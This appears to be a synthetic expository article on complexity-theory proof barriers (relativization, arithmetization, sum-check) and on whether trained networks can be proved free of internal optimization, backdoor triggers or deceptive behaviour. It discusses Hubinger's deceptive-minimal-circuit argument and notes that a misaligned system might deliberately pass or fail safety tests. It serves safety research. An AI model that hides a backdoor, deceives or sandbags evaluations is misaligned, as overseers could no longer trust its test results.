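# Complexity-theory proof barriers and proofs that learned circuits are safe

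## What kinds of proof about a learned circuit are in question?

Computational complexity theory is the study of how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires. Its best-known open question, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Since the 1970s, complexity theorists have proved several theorems, called barriers, which show that whole families of argument cannot settle this question.

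Researchers in AI safety have a superficially similar problem. Training a neural network produces a very long list of numbers that nobody chose by hand, and the researchers would like to prove that certain things are absent from the network. One of these is internal optimization, in which the network internally searches for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it represents. Whether anything like the barriers limits such proofs depends a good deal on what the researchers want to prove, and about which networks.

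### Circuits, size and depth

A circuit is a fixed network of gates that computes an output from an input of a set length. For example, a circuit with two input bits, x and y, can have three gates. An OR gate takes both bits and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. A NAND gate takes the same two bits and outputs 1 unless both are 1. An AND gate then takes the results of the other two gates and outputs 1 only if both are 1. The circuit therefore outputs 1 exactly when x and y differ. This output is the parity of the two bits, which is 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd.

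The size of this circuit is 3, the number of its gates, and its depth is 2, the length of the longest path from an input to the output. (Conventions differ slightly. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, count the inputs as gates too, which would make the size 5.)

A circuit takes inputs of one fixed length. For a problem whose inputs come in all lengths, complexity theorists therefore use a circuit family, with one circuit for each length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. They consider polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, small and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, impractical.

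### Neural networks as circuits

A threshold unit, the oldest kind of artificial neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a set level. With two weights of 1, it is an OR gate if the level is 1 and an AND gate if the level is 2. With two weights of −1 and a level of −1, it is a NAND gate. The three-gate circuit above is therefore a small neural network.

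Modern networks mostly use other units. The simplest is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, show how to make a threshold gate from two ReLUs. Let z be the weighted sum minus the level, with whole-number weights, so that z is a whole number. Then ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) equals 1 when z is at least 0 and 0 when z is −1 or less, which matches the threshold gate's output. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, go further and replace each gate of essentially any circuit with a small ReLU network. The resulting network reproduces the circuit exactly on a digital computer, with about as many neurons as the circuit had gates.

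The opposite direction, from network to circuit, matters more for proofs about trained networks. A computer stores every weight and every intermediate value in a fixed number of bits. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes a few hundred AND, OR and NOT gates, and adding or comparing them takes fewer. Replacing each arithmetic step of the network with the gates that perform it gives a Boolean circuit with the same outputs as the network, rounding errors included. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe this translation for the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, by building a small circuit for each part of a layer and connecting these circuits. The depth of the full circuit does not grow with the input because the number of layers does not.

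The assumption of fixed precision matters here. Krishnan and Mossel exhibit a function that multiplies together the square roots of whichever primes the input bits select. A narrow ReLU network of depth n + 1 computes it exactly. They prove that for any network of width w and depth d that computes it exactly, wᵈ must grow at least in proportion to 2ⁿ, which rules out shallow networks of reasonable width. But the theorem requires the output to be correct to infinitely many digits. A polynomial-size circuit of constant depth can compute the function to a polynomial number of binary digits. The hardness comes entirely from digits that no computer stores, so the Boolean picture is the right one for networks that people actually run.

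A learned circuit, then, is a circuit, usually a neural network with fixed weights, that a training procedure found and nobody designed.

### The complexity classes

P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, such as computing a given circuit's output on a given input by evaluating the gates in order. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate, a string that lets an efficient checker confirm the answer. One example is whether a given circuit outputs 1 on at least one input, where any such input is a certificate. coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates, such as whether a circuit outputs 0 on every input.

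Suppose an output of 1 means the network has done something forbidden. Then the example for P is running a single test, the example for NP is searching for a failure, and the example for coNP is deciding whether the network has no failures. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the search problem is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP, even for AND-OR circuits of depth 2. P versus NP was still open when he wrote the post in late November 2026.

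P/poly is the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve. Each input length may have its own circuit, and no single algorithm has to generate them all, so the class contains all of P and also some problems that no algorithm can solve. One such problem is to decide, given a string of n ones, whether the nth computer program ever halts. For each n, a trivial circuit outputs the right constant. The example is artificial, but it shows that a circuit can contain facts that nobody derived from a general rule, as network weights often do.

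A circuit lower bound is a proof that no circuit below a stated size or depth computes a given function. Complexity theorists want these bounds mainly because P and NP differ if even one NP problem lies outside P/poly.

Two much weaker classes matter for neural networks. AC0 contains the functions that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can compute using AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs. Adding two binary numbers is in AC0. TC0 also allows threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set value, and it contains the multiplication of two binary numbers. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0 because its circuits cannot compute the parity of n bits, as was proved in the early 1980s. A threshold network of depth two can compute parity with a number of hidden units proportional to n, as *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes.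 Nobody has shown that TC0 is smaller than P.

According to results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect, one forward pass of a standard transformer is in AC0 if its numbers have a constant number of bits, and in TC0 if the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length. The difference comes from attention, which averages information over all positions, because averaging n numbers at logarithmic precision takes threshold gates. These limits apply to a single pass. If a transformer can write polynomially many intermediate tokens before answering, one idealized version can solve exactly the problems in P.

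### What counts as a barrier

Gasarch's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), an October post in Computational Complexity, distinguishes papers that state informally that "our methods cannot be extended" from papers that prove it. His example of such a proof is about oracles, black boxes that answer questions of a fixed kind in one step. P equals NP with some oracles but not with others, so no argument that would work unchanged with every oracle can settle P versus NP.

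Here, "proof barrier" means only the formal sort, a theorem that no argument of a specified kind can prove a specified result. Most of the achievement is in defining that kind of argument precisely enough to reason about it. The oracle theorem is the barrier called relativization. Algebrization extends it to arguments that also use certain algebraic extensions of the oracle. The natural proofs barrier applies to proofs of lower bounds that rely on an easily tested property shared by a good fraction of all functions, and it is conditional on an assumption from cryptography. A barrier shows that any proof of the result must be of another kind, not that the result is false or unprovable.

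The word "barrier" is also used more loosely. Krishnan and Mossel give the label "Barrier" to a theorem about ReLU networks that output a single bit. If such networks, with polynomial width and weights of polynomially many bits, cannot compute an explicit function unless their depth grows with n, then that function lies outside TC0. Proving that any explicit function lies outside TC0 is a long-standing open problem. The theorem is therefore a good reason to expect such a depth requirement to be hard to prove, but it doesn't rule out any method of proof, and a single new idea about threshold circuits could lead to progress on both problems.

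### Why compare safety proofs with lower bounds?

One can prove that something exists by producing an example. An algorithm shows that a problem is easy, and an input on which a network misbehaves shows that the network is unsafe. But no single example can prove that something doesn't exist. To prove that no circuit with s gates computes a function, one has to show that every such circuit errs on some input, and the number of these circuits grows faster than exponentially in s. Proving that a network never misbehaves is similarly difficult. If the network reads 1,000 bits, it has about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs, and testers will see almost none of them. Claims about mechanism have the same problem, since a proof that a network contains no internal optimization has to exclude every form in which the weights might encode it.

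Lower bounds are also where mathematicians have the longest experience of how proofs of absence go wrong. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost all functions of n bits need circuits of size around 2ⁿ/n. Proving that an explicit function is hard is much more difficult, and in July 2026 Krishnan and Mossel still listed superpolynomial lower bounds against TC0 as a central open problem. Safety could have the same gap, where we might have strong grounds for thinking that most networks lack some defect but no way to prove that the network we want to deploy lacks it.

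That last comparison is only an analogy. A lower bound must show that no circuit in some class computes a given function, whereas a safety proof usually covers the possible inputs or internal mechanisms of one known circuit. Someone proving safety can therefore use the circuit's weights, which might help a great deal or hardly at all.

### Claims about a class, a circuit or a training procedure

A class statement is a claim about every circuit within some limit of size, depth or gate type. All circuit lower bounds are class statements. One relevant to safety might be that no transformer with a constant number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve a certain planning problem in one forward pass. If so, no such network can contain a complete solver for that problem that runs within a pass, however it was trained. Such results follow directly from circuit lower bounds. As *Circuit Complexity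 of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) points out, these transformers cannot solve any problem outside TC0 (in a version that requires an efficient recipe for building the circuits). But nobody has proved the necessary lower bound for planning problems in P. There are unconditional theorems for transformers with constant precision, which cannot take a majority vote over n bits because AC0 circuits cannot, but this is a rather modest limitation.

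Such statements about complexity classes also describe how circuit size grows with input length. A particular network with one context length has a fixed size, so a theorem about TC0 constrains it only if someone works out the constants.

A single-circuit statement is a claim about one particular circuit, such as a trained network. The standard safety example is a backdoor. Somebody may have modified a model to behave differently on a particular trigger input, and one wants to prove that the model has no such trigger. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that it may be impossible to detect a backdoor before the system meets its trigger, and asks when defence is possible. If a program can quickly recognise the forbidden behaviour, the claim "this network has no trigger" has the coNP form described above, so finding one trigger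 would disprove it, but a million tests that found none would not prove it.

A training statement is a claim that a given training procedure will, with high probability, produce a circuit with some property. An example is the claim that gradient descent on a particular dataset, from random starting weights, yields a network without a hidden optimizer in at least 99.9% of runs. The agenda on UK AISI's *Learning Theory* page mentions a hidden optimizer as one way a model that did well in training might act unsafely elsewhere.

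This probability is different from the share of inputs on which a trained model fails, which learning theory typically bounds by some small ε, treating the failures as if they occurred at random. UK AISI objects that the worst case for safety is a capable model that can choose which inputs it fails on. If ε is one in a million, a model that answers a billion queries may fail a thousand times, and those failures would be much more dangerous if they occurred where they do the most harm than if they occurred at random.

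Proving a class statement proves the property for every circuit in the class and for any training procedure that always produces a circuit in the class. But a proof about one network may not apply to another, and a training statement doesn't establish whether a particular network came from a run that produced a circuit without the property.

The classical barriers are theorems about class statements only. Relativization and algebrization concern proofs that compare whole complexity classes, as P versus NP does. The natural proofs barrier concerns circuit lower bounds, and *Why are circuit lowerbounds so difficult?* (Arora and Barak, 2007) introduces it as part of the answer to its title question. None of them is about a given network or a training procedure. They don't rule out that a particular trained network might have a short safety proof that is easy to find, and a proof that P and NP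 differ would not by itself certify any network. Until someone proves a new theorem, invoking the barriers against a single-circuit statement or a training statement is arguing by analogy.

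## Can "no unwanted internal optimization" be stated as a theorem?

Proving that a network contains no unwanted internal optimization requires a mathematical definition of it, and the field has no accepted one. The usual starting point is an informal definition from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective function that it explicitly represents. If training produces such a system, the system is called a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective need not match the base objective, which the training procedure uses to select networks. *Deep Learning for Physicists*, an introduction to the field from November 2026, still explains the idea at about this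 level of precision.

The definition concerns how a system works rather than what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do so.

### What a formal version must fix

The theorem would need to define what counts as searching a space. An image classifier typically computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers do not in general perform optimization, yet picking the best-scoring label fits the wording of their definition fairly well. One could exclude classifiers by requiring that the circuit apply the same scoring function to every candidate. But training rarely produces exact copies of a computation, so the definition would have to specify how similar the scoring computations must be. Some optimizers also never list candidates, such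 as a program that finds the minimum of a quadratic function by solving for the point where its slope is zero.

It is also unclear what it means for weights to represent an objective. Reading an objective out of a network requires a decoder. If the decoder can be arbitrarily powerful, it can compute the objective by itself, and then every network represents every objective. So the definition has to limit the decoder's power.

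Finally, the definition must specify which objectives are unwanted. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes and is rewarded for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red. An agent that aims to reach doors and one that aims to reach red things therefore earn the same reward in training, and they behave differently only when the doors are blue. A formal version needs a list of permitted objectives, or some way to compare objectives on inputs outside the training data. In the simplest case the list is empty, because the designers wanted no internal optimization at all.

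A theorem might then be that the circuit C has no sub-circuit and decoder of size at most s for which three conditions all hold: the decoder reads off the scores of at least k candidates under a single objective, that objective is not on the permitted list, and C's output depends on which candidate scores best. This is only a sketch, and which networks pass would depend on the choice of s, k and the permitted list.

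### One function, with and without a search

Suppose a fan has four speeds, 0 to 3, and each step of speed cools a room by 2 degrees. A controller reads how many degrees too warm the room is, a whole number t from 0 to 7, and chooses a speed.

We can build the controller as a lookup table with eight entries, which outputs 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 for t = 0, 1, ..., 7. We can also build it as a loop that computes the remaining error |t − 2a| for each speed a and outputs the speed with the smallest error, or the lower speed in a tie. At t = 5 the errors are 5, 3, 1 and 1, so the loop outputs 2. As a circuit, the loop becomes four copies of the error calculation followed by comparisons.

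The two controllers output the same speed for all eight readings, but only the loop searches. Its search space is the four speeds, and its objective is the error. A controller can even produce the same speeds with no gates, by dropping the last bit of t's three-bit binary form.

Whether a circuit contains a search is therefore a property of its structure, and two circuits that compute the same function can differ in this property. Testing all eight inputs reveals only the function. Any test that relies on the function alone must give the same result for the table and the loop, so it is wrong about one of them. This proof applies to every function that circuits can compute both with and without a search.

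In practice we also know a network's size, which helps a little because it rules out a complete lookup table, which would be impossibly large for 1,000-bit inputs. But a compact shortcut, like dropping the last bit, might still compute the same function. To infer from behaviour and size that a network performs a search, one would have to prove a circuit lower bound, namely that no circuit of that size can compute the function without a search.

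Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, make the same distinction for neuroscience, where a description that captures only a circuit's inputs and outputs misses how it computes. They require a reverse engineer to find the smallest set of changes that gives a system some desired behaviour. They prove that this goal is undecidable in general, using Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide nontrivial questions about the behaviour of arbitrary programs. A single learned circuit is a more hopeful case, because brute force can in principle settle any definition that refers only to finitely many inputs, sub-circuits and decoders, although the amount of computation required is still an obstacle.

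### Attempts at a definition

The earlier attempts are mostly behavioural. Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as a physically closed system that contains both the optimizer and whatever it optimizes, and that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. The room and its fan together fit this definition whichever controller we install, so it describes only the controller's behaviour. Checking it would first require a measure of how small the target set is, and then following the system from many starting states.

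In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that Flint's definition doesn't specify which part of the system is the agent. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse goes right because the cheese is usually there. If an experimenter started putting the cheese on the left, and the mouse could learn about the change, it would change its policy. In contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would not adapt to a wider pipe.

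This definition depends on behaviour under interventions. Given the results of enough experiments, an algorithm can identify the decisions and objectives in a system. Kenton and colleagues prove the algorithm correct under several assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every intervention. In its basic form, the algorithm tries every combination of settings of the other variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

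Under this definition, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but generally not the network it produces, because a network with frozen weights doesn't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. Likewise, if each fan speed came to cool the room by 3 degrees, the table would not change its rule, and neither would the loop, which has the number 2 built in. So it could be quite easy to prove that a frozen network is not an agent in this sense, but the proof would not rule out an internal search.

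MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how well a goal predicts behaviour. For each level of performance on a given utility function, they take the most random policy that reaches this level. They then pick whichever of these policies π′ best predicts the choices of the actual policy π. For a single decision D based on an observation S, the score is

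MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[log π′(D | S) − log(1/m)],

where m is the number of options and the average is over the system's actual choices. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. It is the improvement over guessing uniformly at random. A mouse with two options scores log 2, or about 0.69, if it always goes to the cheese, 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time, and 0 if it moves at random. By the same formula, the fan controller scores about 1.13 out of a possible 1.39 when all eight readings are equally likely (ties cost it the rest). The table and the loop get the same score.

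One can compute MEG in small simulated environments, but MacDermott and colleagues warn that it may be intractable in large ones. When the utility function is unknown and a neural network has to stand in for it, their algorithm gives only a lower bound, but proving that goal-directedness is absent requires an upper bound. The score also depends on which variables one considers. Every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, and a low score may just mean that one left out the relevant variable. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes another behavioural measure, which compares how likely a policy is under two ways of sampling policies, one more goal-directed than the other. Any estimate of it is relative to those two sampling methods.

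Several newer definitions refer to the network's internals. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a language model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that plans represents "accountant" and therefore continues with "an" rather than "a". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and only the largest was consistently good at this. Setting the internal features for the planned word to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five often corrected failures. On rhyming couplets, the models often chose a rhyme early but seldom chose the preceding words to lead up to it.

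This definition is structural, and one can test it experimentally, one prompt at a time.

However, this condition does not define internal optimization. It involves no objective and no comparison of alternatives, so a network could satisfy it without searching. Failing to find such features is also weak evidence that they are absent, because they come from auxiliary networks that imitate parts of the model imperfectly.

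A theorem would need a structural definition that gives an answer for every circuit, and work on planning in language models shows how careful that definition has to be. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates information that a probe can read from a model's activations from information that affects what the model does. Only one model in the study, Gemma-3-27B, had a causally active planning site at the line break. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives causal criteria for labelling each step as planning or improvisation, but reports examples where the criteria give no sure answer.

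*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measurable structural condition for agency. Under this condition, the rules by which a system transforms its input must change with its earlier activity. A circuit with fixed weights that runs once fails this condition, whether or not it searches.

Behaviour can still tell us something about what a network encodes. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that one can extract an approximate model of an environment from the policy of any agent that achieves a wide enough range of goals there. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n measures how much planning the goals require. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their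 environment or act randomly. But the extraction uses only the agent's choices, and would work equally well on a lookup table with the same policy, so the theorem doesn't establish that the agent uses a model to choose.

Some researchers doubt that an objective definition is possible. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of agency depends on prior choices, such as where to draw the system's boundary and which goals count as meaningful. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be described as having that goal. The argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a formal proof to future work.

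In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not directly encode goals, but the experiment seems too weak to support that conclusion. Running each network on examples from both tasks would presumably reveal which one it had learned, in which case the information was in the weights and the classifiers did not extract it.

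A theorem can allow for frame-dependence by specifying the frame in its statement, just as the sketch above specifies limits on decoders and candidates. A network could still pass under the chosen frame and fail under one that matters more. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, also points out that even a good definition may not let anyone decide real cases.

### Are the smallest circuits free of optimizers?

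One can also ask which circuits ought to be free of internal optimization, and hope to find the definition while proving that they are. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked in *Open question* whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon", meaning a system with its own goals that performs well only because doing so currently serves them.

Christiano suspected that it can't. If part of the circuit works out whether to predict well, and the answer is yes, replacing that part with a constant "yes" would give a smaller circuit that solves the problem equally well. The fan controller fits this intuition, since its smallest version just drops a bit and does no search.

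He saw the lack of a definition as the most serious obstacle to a proof, but he also worried that the daemon's reasoning might be impossible to separate from the rest of the circuit. In the extreme case of cryptographic obfuscation, no efficient procedure could turn the daemon into a smaller circuit that still solves the problem. This informal argument rules out efficient constructive proofs, but one might still prove that a smaller circuit exists without showing how to find it. Such a result would also be hard to use, because proving that a given circuit is the smallest for its task requires proving a circuit lower bound.

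In 2019 Evan Hubinger argued, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, that the smallest circuit can go wrong after all. He calls a policy deceptive if it meets some test for malign behaviour on some input. The argument goes as follows:

1. Assume that there is a varied set of tasks, such as classifying an image according to the training data supplied with it, for which the smallest circuit that reaches some average performance is a learner. It searches for a good policy for the task at hand and then runs that policy.
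2. Assume that on at least one of these tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive.
3. Combine the tasks into a single task, which begins by drawing one of the originals at random and then continues exactly as that one would, with the same rewards.
4. Average performance on the set is now simply performance on the combined task, so the same circuit is the smallest for it. Whenever the draw gives the bad task, the circuit runs a deceptive policy. So there is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

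The smallest learning procedure need not find the smallest policies, so any property that minimality guarantees for the outer circuit may not hold for the policies that circuit learns.

One commenter noted that steps 3 and 4 use no facts about deception or search, so they would work for any other predicate. They show only that a deceptive smallest circuit exists for a set of tasks if and only if one exists for a single task. Hubinger agreed that the proof is more general and said that the details about search were there to make the assumptions plausible.

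Another commenter doubted the first assumption, arguing that people use machine learning to recognise images because they can't write a direct program for it. Such a program would be faster, and the smallest circuit doesn't have to be one that anybody could find. Hubinger replied that a lookup table grows with every added task, while a learning algorithm does not. He thought it would be hard to beat something like gradient descent at finding the minimum for a large enough family of convex functions. The commenter conceded the point about tables for infinite sets of inputs, but still expected good heuristics to beat general search.

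Neither side has a proof. The step from many tasks to one is sound, but the conclusion about minimal circuits depends on both assumptions. Proving the first assumption would require showing that every circuit without a learning step is larger, which is again a lower bound.

### Behavioural claims as substitutes

Hubinger's argument replaces an internal property with malign behaviour, and someone who wants a theorem about a trained network could do the same. Let B be the set of outputs that some checker recognises as catastrophic, and let inputs x come from a distribution 𝒟. The claim is then that

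Pr[C(x) ∈ B] ≤ ε.

This claim doesn't refer to searches or objectives, and sampling can provide evidence for it. About three million independent tests without a failure support an ε of one in a million at 95% confidence. A stronger claim is that C(x) is not in B for any input. One could also claim that the network's output stays the same if we change only the cues about whether it is being tested. This would rule out one form of deception without defining a goal.

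The probability bound does not cover unfamiliar inputs. On mazes with red doors, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things both have a failure rate of zero, so the bound holds for both. A proof about their objectives would distinguish them without a test on a blue door. Both success and failure on behavioural tests can also be misleading. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a system with misaligned goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when this is useful to it, while an ordinary failure may only reflect a lack of ability.

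Defining B also brings back some of the original difficulty. A checker may detect instructions for making a poison, but a harmful plan can be spread over thousands of outputs that are each innocuous.

The claim about all inputs loses much less. If a network never produces a catastrophic output, and B covers every catastrophe, it hardly matters whether a search produced its acceptable outputs. Structure would matter again if someone modified or retrained the network. Changing one entry in the fan's lookup table affects one reading, but changing the 2 in the loop to a 1 alters the speed for five of the eight readings.

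## What do relativization and algebrization rule out?

In 1975, nearly every known proof in complexity theory would still have worked if all the programs in it could consult the same oracle. The relativization barrier therefore applied to almost all the methods complexity theorists had, including their main one, diagonalization. The algebrization barrier covers the algebraic methods that got past relativization around 1990.

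### Diagonalization

A proof by diagonalization constructs a problem on which every program in some class makes a mistake. The standard example is the proof of the time hierarchy theorem, that programs can solve more problems if they have more time. In *Diagonalization*, Arora and Barak (2006) prove the simple case that some problem can be solved in n¹·⁵ steps but not in any constant multiple of n steps.

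The proof relies on programs being strings, which means they can serve as inputs. Let D be a program that takes a string x of length n, treats x as a program, and simulates x on input x for n¹·⁴ steps. D outputs 1 if the simulation ends with a 0, and outputs 0 if it ends with a 1 or runs out of time.

Suppose some program M gave the same answers as D but needed only cn steps, for some constant c. Simulating M takes about log n times as long as running it, which is still less than n¹·⁴ steps for large enough n. If M is too short a string, we can pad it with useless instructions without changing its answers. When D gets the padded M as its input, the simulation finishes in time, and D outputs the opposite of what M outputs on the same string. So M does not give the same answers as D.

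The argument is called diagonalization because D reverses every entry on the diagonal of a table with a row for each program and a column for each input. With a larger gap in running time, the same argument shows that P differs from EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

This proof uses only the facts that programs can be written as strings and that one program can simulate another without much overhead. It does not depend on how M arrives at its answers.

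Both facts remain true if we give every program the same oracle. Programs are still strings, and the simulator still works because it can make the simulated program's oracle queries itself and return the answers. The time hierarchy theorem therefore holds with every oracle, which is what it means to say that the theorem relativizes.

### Two oracles with opposite answers

Let P(O) and NP(O) be the versions of P and NP in which every program, including the one that checks certificates, may query the oracle O. In *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975) constructed an oracle A for which P(A) = NP(A) and an oracle B for which P(B) ≠ NP(B).

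Oracle A is so powerful that certificates no longer help, which makes the two classes equal. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding whether a formula with quantifiers is true, such as "for every bit x there is a bit y such that x and y differ". Every other problem in PSPACE translates efficiently into a question of this form, and A answers these questions. P(A) therefore contains all of PSPACE, since a program can translate its problem and ask A once.

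Every problem in NP(A) is also in PSPACE, because a program with polynomial memory can try each certificate in turn, reusing the same memory, and can compute A's answers itself. So P(A), NP(A) and PSPACE are the same class.

Oracle B instead hides a needle in a haystack. It answers "yes" to a few strings and "no" to all others. Consider the problem of deciding, given n ones, whether B says "yes" to any string of length n. This problem is in NP(B), because such a string is a certificate that a checker can confirm with one query. To keep it out of P(B), we build B in stages, with one stage for each polynomial-time program:

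1. Choose a length n that is longer than any string whose answer we have already fixed, and large enough that the program's time limit is less than 2ⁿ steps.
2. Run the program on n ones. If it asks about a string whose answer we have fixed, repeat that answer. Otherwise answer "no", and fix that answer permanently.
3. If the program outputs "yes", fix the answer to "no" for every string of length n. If it outputs "no", pick a string of length n that it did not ask about, and fix the answer for that string to "yes".

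Either way, the program is wrong about n ones. For example, if its time limit is n³ steps and n is 20, it can look up at most 8,000 of the 1,048,576 strings of length 20. Changing the answer for one of the others doesn't affect what the program did. After this construction, itself a diagonalization, has gone through a stage for every program, each program is wrong on at least one input, so the problem is not in P(B).

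Suppose someone proves P ≠ NP using only the two facts about strings and simulation. Both facts hold when every program can query A, so the same proof would show that P(A) ≠ NP(A), which is false. A proof that P = NP by a general method for simulating certificate checkers would likewise contradict the result for B. According to Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2006), these results ruled out most of the approaches researchers had tried.

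Baker and colleagues thought ordinary diagonalization was unlikely to settle P versus NP, and that studying specific, natural problems offered a better chance. Any successful proof has to use some fact about real computation that can fail when programs have an oracle. The Cook–Levin theorem, already known at the time, is one such fact. It translates every problem in NP into a question about whether a simple formula is satisfiable, by describing each step of the checker with a small piece of formula. An oracle's answer takes one step, but in general no small formula describes it, and the theorem fails for some oracles. As Arora and Barak point out, using such a fact is necessary but not sufficient to settle P versus NP.

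Whether a result relativizes also depends on how programs access the oracle. Baker and colleagues report an observation by Paul Morris about a model in which the oracle's contents are written in order on a tape. In that model, if P equals NP, then the two classes are equal with every oracle, so constructing an oracle like B would prove P ≠ NP. Garlík, Gryaznov and colleagues note in *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026) that it is unclear what relativization implies for low-depth circuit classes. These include TC0, the class most relevant to a single forward pass of a transformer.

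### Turning formulas into polynomials

The first really convincing results that do not relativize used arithmetization, which replaces the gates of a formula with arithmetic. NOT a becomes 1 − a, a AND b becomes ab, and a OR b becomes a + b − ab. The formula "x OR y" therefore becomes the polynomial

p(x, y) = x + y − xy.

When x and y are bits, p gives the same answers as the formula. But we can also evaluate p at other numbers, where the formula has no meaning. For example, p(5, 7) = −23.

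Adding up p over the four possible pairs of bits gives 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, the number of inputs that satisfy the formula. For a formula with 1,000 variables, the sum would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ terms. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced the sum-check protocol in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*. The protocol lets a prover with unlimited computing power convince a verifier with very little computing power that such a sum is correct, even if the verifier doesn't trust the prover.

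All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, say 101. Here is the first round for p, following the general description in Georgetown University's *Lecture 4*:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 3.
2. The prover sends a polynomial g(X) in one variable, which is supposed to equal p(X, 0) + p(X, 1). An honest prover sends X + 1.
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed sum. Here 1 + 2 = 3.
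4. The verifier picks a random number r from 0 to 100, say 5, and sends it to the prover. The prover now has to show that p(5, 0) + p(5, 1) equals g(5), which is 6.

The new claim has the same form as the old one, but with one variable fewer.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that the sum is 4. Sending X + 1 would fail the check in step 3, so the prover has to send something else, such as 2X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 do add up to 4. Two different lines agree at one point at most, and these two agree only at X = 0. Unless the verifier happens to pick 0 (probability 1/101), the prover is left with another false claim. With r = 5, the prover would have to show that a sum is 11 when it is really 6. After the last round, no variables are left to sum over, and the verifier checks a single value of p directly. A larger prime makes the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim as small as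 we like.

The protocol would not work with the formula alone, because two formulas can disagree on just one of 2ⁿ inputs, and a random test would almost certainly miss it. Two different low-degree polynomials over a large field disagree almost everywhere, so a random test would very likely detect the difference.

IP is the class of problems for which an untrusted prover can convince a randomized, polynomial-time verifier of every true "yes" answer, but has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one. Sum-check shows that IP contains coNP, because a prover can show that a formula has no satisfying input by proving that the sum is 0. Adi Shamir extended the protocol to formulas with quantifiers, adding steps that stop the degree of the polynomials from doubling at each stage, and so showed that IP contains PSPACE. Polynomial memory is also enough to compute the best possible prover's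 strategy, so IP = PSPACE.

### Why IP = PSPACE does not relativize

If programs can query an oracle, the formulas that describe them contain oracle gates. The protocol runs as before until the last step, when the verifier has to evaluate the polynomial at a point such as (5, 7). For an AND gate, the verifier just multiplies 5 by 7. But an oracle is defined only on strings of bits, so it has no value at (5, 7).

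A cleverer proof could not avoid this problem, because IP = PSPACE is false with some oracles. Suppose a prover wants to convince a verifier that an oracle answers "no" to every string of length n. If the oracle instead answers "yes" to exactly one of those strings, a dishonest prover can send the same messages that an honest prover would send if every answer were "no". The verifier can notice the difference only by querying that one string among 2ⁿ, which is very unlikely in polynomial time for most choices of the string. A program with polynomial memory has time to query every string in turn.

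Researchers are still finding oracles of this kind. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports one from Bouland, Huang and colleagues that puts BQP outside IP. BQP is the class of problems that quantum computers can solve efficiently, and without an oracle it is inside PSPACE and therefore inside IP. So an oracle for which a statement fails is a reason to look for a different kind of proof, but poor evidence that the statement is false.

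### The algebrization barrier

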